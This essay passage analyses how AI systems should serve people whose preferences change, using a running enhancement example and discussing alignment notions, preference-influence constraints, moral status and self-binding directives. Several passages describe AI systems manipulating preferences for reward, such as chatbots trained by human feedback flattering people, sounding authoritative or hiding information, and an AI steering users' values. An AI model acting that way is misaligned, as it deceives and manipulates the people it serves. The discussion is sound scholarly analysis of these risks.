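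A defender of the weighted average could reply that 0 is too generous a rating for Z. If the scale went lower and Helen rated Z below −10, X would beat it at *w* = 0.2. But she would then have a reason to exaggerate whenever she disliked a proposal, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it would be hard to stop a person's different selves from voting strategically. A better reply is that, under Pettigrew's rule, Helen could give the self after Z almost no weight because they would have so little in common. But whoever sets the weights would then have to recognize what is wrong with Z, because the formula has no way to detect it.

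A much weaker form of the same incentive already exists in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. People judge the answers after reading them, so Carroll and colleagues liken the method to final reward. A model can do well by giving better answers, but also by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

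### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it means for an AI to serve someone whose preferences can change. The table applies each one to Helen, assuming that her ratings would not change if the AI did nothing.

| Notion | Whose ratings count | What the AI would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Helen's at the start | M |
| Real-time reward | Helen's at each moment | Z, if she lives long enough afterwards |
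| Final reward | Helen's at the end | Z |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the AI | M |
| Constrained real-time reward | Helen's at each moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | R |
| Myopic reward | Helen's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | M, then X |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version of her that the developers consider correct | Depends on the version |
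| ParetoUD | Those of every version of her that the AI could bring about | M |

Initial reward looks good here, since the AI would reject Z and give Helen what she wants today. But after M she would ask for X, and the AI would keep refusing for the rest of her life. It might also try to talk her out of wanting X. Initial reward also doesn't always prevent unwelcome changes. The paper borrows Parfit's example of a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would come to hate it.

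Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by letting a person's standards develop as they would have without the AI. Helen's standards wouldn't have changed without it, so for her this rule works the same way as initial reward. Constrained real-time reward is stricter. M would raise her rating of X from 30 to 80, which counts as influence, so the AI couldn't give her M even though she wants it. In most of the paper's examples, this rule allows only inaction.

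The myopic AI behaves like the naive chooser and ends up giving Helen X. Coherent extrapolated volition and other ways of idealizing a person are forms of privileged reward. Developers who idealized Helen would get M or X, depending on the method they used.

ParetoUD is one of the paper's own proposals. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which means every possible version of the person considers the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, the AI looks for one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. M passes because Helen prefers it to R today (70 to 60), after M (75 to 50) and after X (30 to 20), and would be indifferent after Z. X and Z fail because Helen today rates them below R.

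Carroll and colleagues worry that ParetoUD is too cautious. For Bob, Diana and the poet, it allows only inaction. The same could easily happen in Helen's case. Suppose the clinic also offered a procedure that made people hate all enhancement. If Helen underwent it, she would rate R above M. That possible objection would block M even if nobody ever used the procedure, because the test covers every version of her that the AI could bring about.

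The test can also permit odd interventions. Charlie, another of the paper's characters, wants to drink two glasses of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can raise his target to three, so that he drinks two, by making him more anxious about dehydration. Every version of Charlie prefers this to inaction, so it passes the test. The paper marks the result as hard to assess.

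The paper concludes that all eight notions either risk encouraging influence people wouldn't want or are too cautious to be useful. It still expresses cautious hope, because people manage to help friends and children through changes without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Standards for a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should train an AI to meet the standards of a good helper in its role, instead of looking for a better formula. Everyone affected, it argues, should have a say in setting those standards. When someone's basic preferences change through drift, deliberate effort or a transforming experience, the new ones aren't necessarily better informed than the old, so the goal of serving that person's preferences no longer settles what the AI should do.

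They suggest that a good assistant:

- doesn't presume to be certain about what the person wants
- recognizes that some choices are hard, and leaves those to her while making sure she is well informed
- understands that her values may matter more than an immediate request
- lets those values grow and change in acceptable ways, without manipulating or restricting them
- respects other people's preferences and values.

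Developers already do something like this, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. A person who compares two chatbot answers is usually judging whether they are helpful, truthful or harmless, not saying what she would personally like. Another method, constitutional AI, has a model criticize and revise its own answers, then trains it on the revisions.

An assistant that met these standards would describe M and X as well as it could and let Helen decide, without steering her towards Z. She would presumably take M. It would be harder to know what to do if Helen asked for Z herself, perhaps after her brother's death, because she wanted the pain to stop. Respect for her autonomy favours helping her, but respect for her deeper values favours reminding her of what she would lose. A good human friend would probably urge her to wait. The standards also don't settle what the assistant should do when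 Helen asks for X after M. Refusing would limit her ability to act on her new values, but helping would take her to the outcome she most wanted to avoid before she learned of the clinic's new offer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss a technical safeguard relevant to Z. An AI that can earn more reward on some kinds of request than on others has an incentive to manipulate people into making the more rewarding kind. One remedy is to give the AI preferences about how to do each task but none about which task it has. If we treat each version of Helen as a separate task, such an AI would try to serve whichever Helen it had and would have no reason to turn her into someone easier to please. But because M would change her too, the AI would also have no view on whether she should take it, so it could carry out her decision but couldn't recommend one. Nobody yet knows how to build such preferences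 into AI systems at scale.

### Which changes are legitimate

An assistant that allows acceptable value changes but avoids manipulation must be able to tell the two apart. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Nora Ammann, who distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change. Her account centres on self-determination, the extent to which a person shapes her own values and the course of her life. A student who takes up the cello in the hope of learning to love chamber music changes her values legitimately, while an AI that quietly feeds someone whatever makes him more predictable changes his values illegitimately.

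Ammann thinks an AI can do harm by preventing legitimate changes as well as by causing illegitimate ones. She draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's observation that once people express a value as a number, they tend to stop noticing what the number leaves out. Students who chase grades may lose interest in wisdom or curiosity, which grades don't measure well. An AI that optimized the same numbers would make this worse, because it would ignore everything else much more completely than a person would. An assistant that recommended hobbies based on a fixed list of a man's existing tastes might keep him from finding one that surprised him.

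Helen's table is also a set of numbers, so her AI could make this mistake. If it treated her 70 for M and 30 for X as final, it might never mention a conversation or a trip that could have changed her mind.

On this account, Z would be illegitimate if the AI talked Helen into it by playing on her fears. If she chose it freely and with full information, the process would look legitimate, but Z would probably end her ability to determine her values. People correct their values by noticing that something is wrong, and someone who is content with anything wouldn't notice. The AI therefore has a reason to treat Z differently from X, regardless of the size of the ratings. As long as X left Helen responsive to reasons, she could still find fault with her life afterward and change her mind.

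The distinction is hard to apply to less extreme cases. Carroll and colleagues say it is hard to specify which kinds of influence are legitimate, and they designed ParetoUD partly to avoid having to. The tests for whether a preference is a person's own have similar problems. An AI would also have to apply them before the change, when the AI might be the main influence on her.

### Limits on how far preferences may move

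Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want. They cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering users' feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. They therefore want developers to govern how preferences change. An AI would try to improve a person's estimated well-being over time, within five constraints. Z does surprisingly well on several of them.

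*Inner coherence* limits how much a person's immediate wants, practical goals, sense of identity and deeper values may conflict. Someone who is content with anything has no such conflict, so Z passes easily.

*Reflective endorsement* limits how much regret the person may have at the end. Z passes this too, since Helen would regret nothing. M does slightly worse because, after M, Helen would prefer X by five points. An AI that tolerated less than five points of regret would have to reject M but could still accept Z. The constraint uses only the person's final preferences, so it has the same weakness as final reward.

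*Epistemic integrity* forbids the AI from making the person's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape her preferences. Z could leave all of Helen's beliefs unchanged.

*Bounded influence* is a more serious obstacle. It limits how far the AI may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure the distance, and the simplest is to add up the changes in the person's ratings. If we count only Helen's ratings of R, M and X, taking M would change them by 65 points, and taking either X or Z would change them by 140, so no limit could allow X and forbid Z. If we also count her rating of Z, which only taking Z would change, the total for Z rises to 240. A limit of 200 would then forbid only Z, and a limit of 100 would forbid X as well. Breaking the change into small steps wouldn't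 avoid the limit, because the AI always has to compare Helen with the person she would have been under the baseline.

Someone still has to choose the limit, and in Helen's case that choice determines whether X is allowed. Her ratings can't determine the limit, because she would want a low one before X and a high one after it.

The last constraint is *empowerment under uncertainty*. When the AI is unsure what a person wants, or her preferences are unstable, it should keep her options open, including her capacity to develop different beliefs and preferences. This counts strongly against Z, which would leave Helen with no reason to choose one thing over another. It counts against X only if X is hard to reverse or would make her less able to reconsider. Unlike the other four constraints, it has no formula in the paper, so developers would have to work out how to measure it.

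Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their five constraints are the only correct ones, and they leave the limits and the baseline for others to set. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention can protect the wrong preferences. If Helen were becoming addicted to a drug, an AI that helped her stop wanting it would move her preferences away from where they were heading, and a strict enough limit would forbid that.

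## Enhanced people and people who stay as they are

Suppose Helen has taken X, her brother hasn't, and they live in a town of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are radically enhanced. The enhanced residents all want to turn the concert hall into a laboratory, and everyone else wants to keep it. Helen at least chose the change in her own values, but her brother made no such choice and may lose the hall because of what other people have come to want.

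Some critics of enhancement worry mainly about who could afford it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions fears of a divide between a "genobility" and a "genpoor". Free clinics would ease that worry, but some people would still decline enhancement, and the town would still have to decide about the hall. The enhanced residents might claim more than an equal say on the grounds that they have a higher moral status, have more to gain or lose, or are better judges.

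### A status above personhood

A being's moral status is how much it counts morally in its own right. Most people would save a person from a burning building before a cat, and a cat before a rock. If enhancement could raise someone's status further, Helen might now have a stronger claim than her brother to benefits and to protection from harm.

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2009) says he thinks few people believe it is always wrong to sacrifice an innocent person for the benefit of others. He supposes that killing one innocent person would be permissible if it were the only way to prevent the wrongful killing of about 1,000 others. He then imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He finds it plausible that killing one ordinary person could be permissible to save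 only 900 or 950 supra-persons, and that killing one supra-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

These figures don't isolate the effect of status, because McMahan also supposes that supra-persons would live longer and be capable of much greater well-being. If each of them had more to lose by dying, saving 900 of them might matter as much as saving 1,000 of us even if everyone had the same status.

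The philosopher Allen Buchanan replies that personhood is a threshold. Once someone can act for reasons and hold other people to account, getting better at these things doesn't raise her status. People already differ widely in these abilities, and we don't give the best reasoners stronger rights. On this view, X would make Helen an enhanced person with the same status as her brother.

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that merely increasing the capacities people already have wouldn't raise their status. But he thinks several enhancements together might produce a new capacity, much as self-consciousness emerged from simpler capacities in animals, though he concedes that his speculations prove nothing. One of his examples is the ability to experience another person's mental states while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. So Helen's status might rise if she could feel her brother's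 grief directly, but not if she just had a better memory.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, thinks radical enhancement probably could create a moral status higher than personhood. He compares personhood to the intermediate class at a Spanish school, where students vary in ability and small improvements don't move anyone up, but a large enough improvement does. Equality among human beings would then show only that they are all in the same class. Agar adds that we already recognize three levels of status (rocks, sentient animals and persons) and know of no upper limit to practical reasoning, so there is probably a fourth level above ours. Three cases are thin evidence for this, especially since rocks have no moral status at all.

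But Buchanan's threshold also needs a defence. The philosopher Stan Husi finds it implausible that losing some rationality could greatly lower a being's status while no gain in rationality could raise it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* defends only thresholds that make a moderate difference to status, with large differences depending on how far each being is from the line. The paper concludes that no principle can reconcile the equality of persons with their superiority over animals. Someone who wants to keep Helen and her brother equal may therefore have to reconsider whether persons are superior to animals.

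The answer also depends on what gives a being moral status. In *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, Gray (2020) bases it on vulnerability. Radically enhanced people might be able to turn down their pain and choose their moods, so Gray thinks they would have lower moral status than everyone else. It seems more natural to say only that they would need less help. A woman who rarely feels pain matters no less than her neighbours, though she may have a weaker claim to the last dose of morphine.

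### What a higher status would permit

Agar thinks it would be wrong to risk creating beings of higher status, whom he calls post-persons, even if they always behaved justly. We now think it is wrong to kill people in medical experiments, however useful the results, but many of us accept lethal experiments on monkeys. Agar suggests that people are safe from such experiments because no one has a higher status. If post-persons existed, they might be morally entitled to experiment on Helen's brother to cure their own diseases.

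Agar rejects another explanation, that people are protected because they can reason about what to do. Helen's brother could still do that after Helen took X. Agar prefers his own explanation because it fits a pattern in which we feed carrots to rabbits and use monkeys to help people. But carrots, rabbits and monkeys all lack practical reason in Buchanan's sense, so the pattern fits both explanations equally well.

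The philosopher Thomas Douglas agrees with Agar that a higher status may be possible, and thinks Buchanan's attempt to dispel the worry about it fails. But in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), he denies that this would make enhancement wrong. Agar predicts that ordinary people would lose overall, because monkeys have lost overall from the existence of humans. But humans often mistreat monkeys, and Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat anyone. Ordinary people might not end up worse off if justice required post-persons to compensate them for any sacrifice.

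Even uncompensated harm to unenhanced people might not show that enhancement is wrong. Douglas imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add people to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would suffer as a result, but many of the people would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that creating them would be wrong. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), he adds that enhancement might make it easier to justify harming ordinary people without making the overall distribution of protection worse. This may not console Helen's brother, since the protection he lost would have gone to somebody else.

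Nobody has shown that X would raise Helen's status, so the town has good reason to treat its residents as equals. Wrongly assuming a difference in status would mean treating 900 people as inferiors. If the town wrongly assumed equality, the enhanced residents would miss out on some extra consideration but keep all the protection that people have now.

### More to gain or lose

Equal moral status doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Douglas (2012), in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, describes the Interests Model, on which all sentient beings have the same status but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests. A supporter can justify saving a human before a dog because the human has more at stake. Enhanced Helen might similarly have more at stake than her brother if she expected to live for 500 years or felt things far more deeply.

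In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. A theory that tells us to maximize total utility seems to require us to sacrifice everyone to the monster. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could gain much more from resources than people do, for example by running faster, living more cheaply or feeling more intense pleasure. Enhanced humans might have longer lives and stronger feelings, though they couldn't copy themselves as software can.

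Suppose Helen and her brother inherit $100,000. With *b* thousand dollars, he gets a utility of √*b*, so each extra dollar helps him less than the one before. With *h* thousand dollars, Helen gets *k*√*h*, where *k* measures how much more she gains from the same amount. The total is highest when the last dollar does equal good for each of them, which happens when

*h* = *k*²*b*.

| How much more Helen gains (*k*) | Helen's share | Her brother's share |
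|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $99,010 | $990 |

When *k* is 10, moving from an equal split to the split in the last row raises total utility from 77.8 to 100.5 and cuts the brother's utility from 7.1 to 1.

A rule of equal claims gives each of them $50,000 whatever *k* is. The claims have to be to money, because a rule that made the two equally well off would give the brother $99,010 and Helen $990. Neither should lose nearly everything because of how Helen's mind works.

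The value of *k* is also hard to establish, for the same reason that Helen's present and enhanced selves are hard to put on one scale. If her brother took X too, he would get his half back, so maximizing the total would penalize anyone who declined to enhance. If he rates X as low as Helen did at the start, he would have to choose between a life he doesn't want and an inheritance of $990.

A defender of the sum could reply that enhanced people might make everyone richer. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if digital minds made the world enormously wealthy, humans could do very well on a tiny fraction of its resources. If Helen's inventions turned the inheritance into $10 million, her brother's share in the last row would be about $99,000, nearly twice what he would have received from half the original sum. He would have good reason to welcome her inventions, but he could still ask why she should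 decide how to divide the proceeds.

Needs should count for more than other interests. If Helen's new brain required a $60,000 operation to keep her alive, her brother would have a strong reason to give up part of his half. But her wish for a laboratory isn't a need of that kind, however intensely she feels it.

Buchanan himself worries that equal status might not protect ordinary people. According to Gray, he compares them to people who can play only Go Fish, a children's card game, in a room full of bridge players. The bridge players may reasonably leave them out of the game. The Go Fish players can start their own game at another table, but someone who can't follow the contracts in an economy designed for enhanced minds may have nowhere else to work.

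### Listening to better judges

Helen may know things her brother doesn't. Agar compares ordinary people's position to his own in mathematics. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians do. He thinks people should similarly defer to sincere enhanced beings about moral status, because those beings would know more of the relevant facts and reason better about them.

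If the enhanced residents warn that the concert hall's roof will collapse, the town should probably listen, but that doesn't give their preferences extra weight. Once the roof is safe, the question is mainly whether people would rather have music or research, and Helen's better reasoning doesn't make her wish for a laboratory more important than her brother's wish to hear a quartet. The argument from competence has the same limit within one life, and it is weaker between two people because Helen's brother may never become someone who shares her view.

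Moral advice is harder to classify. If there are moral truths, as Agar assumes here, an enhanced person might discover that the town owes more to future patients than to concertgoers. Her brother would have reason to take that seriously, but he would need a way to tell a discovery from a change in taste. He could check whether her predictions about other matters came true, and whether enhanced people who wanted different things agreed with her.

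Advice deserves the most caution when it benefits the adviser. If enhanced people announced that they had a higher moral status, they would be judging their own case. Ordinary people have the same conflict of interest. McMahan says that the belief that nobody could rank above us "seems too congenial to be true". Testimony from either side would be more convincing if it went against the speaker's interests, as when an enhanced person concludes that she counts for no more than her unenhanced brother.

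### Enhancing alignment researchers first

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want an international halt to its development and see making some humans smarter as a possible way to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. They think researchers would get only one real attempt with a superhuman system, so it matters greatly that they can tell when a plausible plan won't work. Other advocates of enhancing human intelligence discuss selecting embryos, editing genes and connecting brains to computers.

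If an enhancement also changed the researchers' values, they might pass the new ones on to the AI. Suppose Helen's brother rates R at 60 and X at 30, as she once did. An AI that used enhanced Helen's ratings, 20 for R and 90 for X, would choose X for him. She would see no error to correct, since the AI would be doing what she now thinks best.

One reply compares enhanced humans with AI systems. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes "augmentation", in which developers start with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. Yudkowsky has likewise argued that a human starts out with much of what people care about, which developers would have to put into an AI. This is a good reason to trust an enhanced researcher more than a new kind of machine. It doesn't show that her values would stay the same, and Bostrom warned that the enhancement might corrupt them.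 Staying near the human range may not be enough either, since even M changes how Helen rates X.

The method of enhancement matters too. A researcher who grew from a selected embryo would have had no adult values for the procedure to change. Her parents and teachers could be unenhanced, and she might share their values as much as any child does. But she would need about twenty years to grow up, so this route depends on a long halt. A brain implant might work sooner, but it could change the values an adult already has.

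Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition offers another reply. He designed it partly to keep the programmers from imposing their own values on everyone else. Enhanced researchers would build an AI to work out what humanity would want, and Helen's brother would count as much as she did. But the researchers would still have to decide how to idealize people, and an enhanced team might believe that nobody was thinking clearly until they saw the appeal of X. Arbital's later account advises against trying the proposal with the first advanced AI. A system limited to particular tasks, such as designing medicines, would need fewer of anyone's values.

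Public approval would be a poor check if most of the public had taken the same enhancement. Blackford points out that enhancing a large proportion of citizens would change the standards by which society later judged the decision to enhance them. A project could guard against this by recording what its researchers wanted before the procedure, and by letting a group that included many unenhanced people choose the AI's goals. Helen's brother might not be able to follow her proof that the AI was safe, but he could still say what he wanted it to do.

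## Small steps, reversal and binding agreements

Helen today and Helen after X would each object to a rule that always favoured the other. They might still accept the same procedure, just as two business partners who disagree about a price may agree to hire a valuer. But the procedure has to specify who decides and when, and those choices usually favour one of the two selves.

### Moderate steps over many generations

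Weak transhumanism, a position dating from 2023, is meant to achieve radical enhancement without the break in values that Agar fears. His objections concern ordinary adults who become radically enhanced and then find their old lives trivial. On this view, nobody would go through that if each generation took only a moderate step beyond what was already normal. If each generation raised some mental capacity by only 15%, that capacity would be about four times today's level after ten generations.

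Under the proposal, an enhancement's effects must be moderate compared with the person's own baseline, which researchers would measure from the age of two. Parents would have to give children some enhancements before birth or in early childhood, when the children have few values or memories to lose. Long gaps would separate the stages, and the public would have a say before each stage. If the only available next step was radical, people should stop. The one exception is for someone who has fallen far behind an enhanced society and wants to catch up. She could choose radical enhancement, but because her old identity might not survive, she would first need the kind of assessment that some countries require for voluntary euthanasia.

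Under these restrictions, Helen could have M but not X. Her distant descendants might have X's abilities without their values changing in adulthood. The proposal avoids most conflicts within a life by enhancing people before they have a ranking of their own, so the preferences of parents and voters count instead. It also gives Helen's generation no say over what later generations choose. Its supporters can accept that radically enhanced people might care little about their unenhanced ancestors, and regard this as part of progress, but Helen might not.

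Small steps can also remove the moment at which anyone would refuse. *Opting* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1985) contrasts big decisions that transform a person with drifting, which can change someone just as much without their ever facing the choice. The economist Alfred Kahn described a similar process in the loss of passenger trains in Ithaca, New York. The railway ran in all weathers, but many travellers used it only when the weather was too bad for planes and buses, so it didn't earn enough to survive. Each traveller chose sensibly for each trip, without ever choosing to have no trains in bad weather.

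Public debate between stages should help by giving people a chance to notice where they are heading, but by then they will have the values that the previous stage gave them. Sunstein's *Second-Order Decisions* (2023) lists taking small steps among the strategies people use when they know they may make mistakes. This works well when people can still recognise a mistake after making it, as when a patient who takes slightly too much of a drug feels ill and cuts the dose. But an enhancement that makes a man slightly less attached to his family also makes him slightly less likely to mind the change.

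One remedy is to compare every step with the original baseline, much like Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence. If the baseline instead moves up after each step, a clinic could get Helen to X by selling her fifty moderate steps. The baseline always moves between generations, because every child starts with a new one.

### Approval from both selves

Under a two-sided veto, Helen could take a step only if she prefers it to staying as she is and would still prefer it afterwards. The table shows how she would rate each step against staying as she is.

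| Step | Original Helen | Helen just before the step | Helen after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| R to M | 70 against 60 | 70 against 60 | 75 against 50 |
| R to X | 30 against 60 | 30 against 60 | 90 against 20 |
| M to X | 30 against 70 | 80 against 75 | 90 against 30 |

M passes because Helen approves of it both before and after. X fails as a single step because she opposes it today. But if she takes M and the AI repeats the test, Helen after M replaces the original Helen as the first voter. Helen after M and Helen after X both approve of X, so it passes even though the veto blocked it as a single step.

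This changes if the original Helen keeps a vote. She rates X 40 points below M, so she would block the second step and Helen would stay at M. She has a strong reason to demand this vote today. Without it, she would have the sophisticated chooser's reason to refuse M as well.

Letting Helen keep the vote permanently is harder to justify. Few people would want the person they were at eighteen to have a veto over their career at fifty. If every later self also kept a vote, each change would need more approvals than the one before. A vote that expired after ten years would only delay X. A permanent vote therefore gives Helen, with her present values, the final say over any further change. If the test is repeated without that vote, whoever exists just before and after each step decides.

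Helen may be able to cast an informed vote on X even if she can't imagine life after it. *Choosing to be changed* argues that *transformative choices* of this kind don't always depend on imagination. In its example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering volunteering in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't know what the work would be like or how it would change her. But she values being a doctor and helping people in need, which gives her a reason to go whatever the experience is like. Helen's commitment to her brother could similarly give her a reason to vote against X.

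Requiring the enhanced self's approval will rarely block an enhancement, because people whose values change tend to approve of the change. The requirement would still protect someone like a nurse who wants to feel her patients' pain more vividly but would find it unbearable once she did. It also ignores how good the resulting life is. Pettigrew raised the same objection to requiring approval both before and after a nudge.

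### Being able to go back

Helen might be more willing to try X if she could undo it. But if the forecast is right, she will never use that option, because after trying X she will rate it at 90 and a return to R at 20.

Reversal is more useful if the forecast may be wrong. In the earlier example without a forecast, Helen thought she would rate X at 90 with probability *p* and at 10 otherwise. If she could return to her old life and rate it at 60 again, the expected rating would be

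90*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 + 30*p*.

X would then beat M's 75 once *p* exceeded 50%, instead of about 81%. This ignores the burden of reversal, the time she spent miserable, and the 30 that Helen gives X today.

Even as insurance, reversal leaves a wide range of bad results uncovered. Enhanced Helen would go back only if she preferred R, which she now rates at 20. If life after X turned out worse than expected and she rated it at 40, she would stay, even though she used to rate her old life at 60. If both selves rate lives on the same scale, reversal protects her from results below 20 but not from those between 20 and 60.

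A temporary trial would avoid relying on enhanced Helen's wish to return. X could wear off after a month, and Helen could then decide, with her old values back, whether to take it permanently. She would know more than she does today, though she might remember the life without understanding what had made it seem so good. This makes her present self the final judge and her enhanced self a source of information. Enhanced Helen would probably see the end of the month as a serious loss and try to extend the trial, so someone else would need the power to end it against her will.

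### Ulysses contracts

Psychiatry has the most developed version of such a power. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) describes a written agreement in which a patient who is well asks doctors to treat her later, under conditions she describes, even if she then refuses. Psychiatrists also call this a self-binding directive. The name "Ulysses contract" comes from the Greek myth in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release.

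Many people with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression, like the idea of binding themselves in advance. In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK surveyed its mailing list, asking whether it was a good idea for someone to want their care plan respected even if they no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 respondents with a diagnosis, 77% said yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*).

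Of these people, 565 gave reasons that the researchers could analyse. Among the 463 in favour, 89% said illness distorted their thinking, and far fewer mentioned benefits such as quicker treatment or greater control. Among the 65 against, about half had practical worries, such as the plan going out of date, and 40% said their thinking was still valid when they were unwell. One of them was happy and productive when manic and didn't want hospital treatment for it, which is much closer to how Helen would feel after X.

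The support may not be typical of all patients. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, counting carers, and those who gave reasons were mostly white British women. Respondents also read at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea. Most respondents were presumably fairly well when they answered, so the survey mainly shows what the earlier self wants.

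*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, 2026), the first case report of a directive in use, follows a woman in her fifties, referred to as Jessica, through a whole episode. In 2021 she asked professionals to follow the plan she had made when well. When she later became manic, she rejected it and said she had written it while depressed. This was plausible, since her doctors had paused the drafting when her mood fell. But the document contained her own statement that she had recovered and a psychiatrist's assessment that she was able to make the decision. Doctors detained her for treatment, and almost a year later she still endorsed her original instructions.

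Her directive had no legal force of its own. In England and Wales, two doctors and an approved mental health professional must agree that detention is necessary and lawful, and a directive can only inform their decision. It also helps only if people read it. Jessica dealt with at least 13 professionals during the crisis, and only two used the document to plan her treatment.

### When the later self is more capable

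Suppose Helen signs a directive today instructing her AI to refuse any request for X after M. Respondents' main reason for binding themselves was that they expected to think less clearly later. That reason wouldn't apply to Helen, who would think more clearly after M than when she signed.

Standing and Lawlor defend Ulysses contracts for patients who are beginning to relapse but could still pass a competence test. Competence comes in degrees, they argue, so a patient may be competent both when she signs and when she later refuses treatment, yet more competent when she signs. This comparison favours the earlier decision in their case but the later one in Helen's. The dementia case suggested that greater capacity doesn't entitle an enhanced self to overrule Helen today, but a binding agreement would let Helen today overrule her more capable later self.

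Their other arguments help Helen somewhat. They think doctors should ask which decision best fits what the patient finds meaningful. For someone whose concern for her children returns after each episode, the answer is usually clear. Helen's concerns would change permanently, so she would give different answers before and after M. Standing and Lawlor also want any restriction to be temporary. They say Ulysses could return to the Sirens later if he still wanted to. On this model, the AI could make Helen wait a year after M before it booked X, in case her new preference was a passing effect of the procedure. If she still preferred X, 80 to 75, it would have to let her go ahead.

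Jessica's case also differs from Helen's because Jessica recovered, so the person who had signed the directive could later say whether the doctors had been right. Helen wouldn't recover from X, because it isn't an illness. She would probably thank the AI whether it restored her old mind or left her alone, so her gratitude couldn't justify either decision.

A promise never to take X would need a different defence. Some ethicists think that respecting a person's autonomy means letting her shape her life over time, which sometimes requires holding her to a plan. Helen might agree to M only because she could rule out X, and it would be unfair for her later self to keep the benefits of M and take X anyway. Contract law usually holds people to promises they regret, but *Binding Future Selves* (2014) notes that courts have been less willing to do so on some matters of great personal significance,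 and the choice of which mind to have is among the most personal.

Forcing a reversal is harder to justify than refusing to help with X. Helen could look for another clinic if the AI refused, but if it restored her old values against her will, it would be treating her much as the dean treated Beth, even though the values had once been hers. So enhanced Helen should normally hold the power to reverse. Others should be able to use it only if X has impaired her and a reversal would help.

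She would prefer X even if the procedure went perfectly, so that preference can't count as evidence of impairment. Better evidence would be that she no longer changed her mind when the facts changed, or couldn't explain decisions that put her in danger. Helen could describe such warning signs in advance, as Jessica did. According to King's College London, researchers who reviewed the debate on self-binding directives want trials with informed consent, capacity assessments, help with drafting and independent review. Helen's reviewers should include enhanced people with no stake in the result, since ordinary doctors might mistake an idea they couldn't follow for a confused one.
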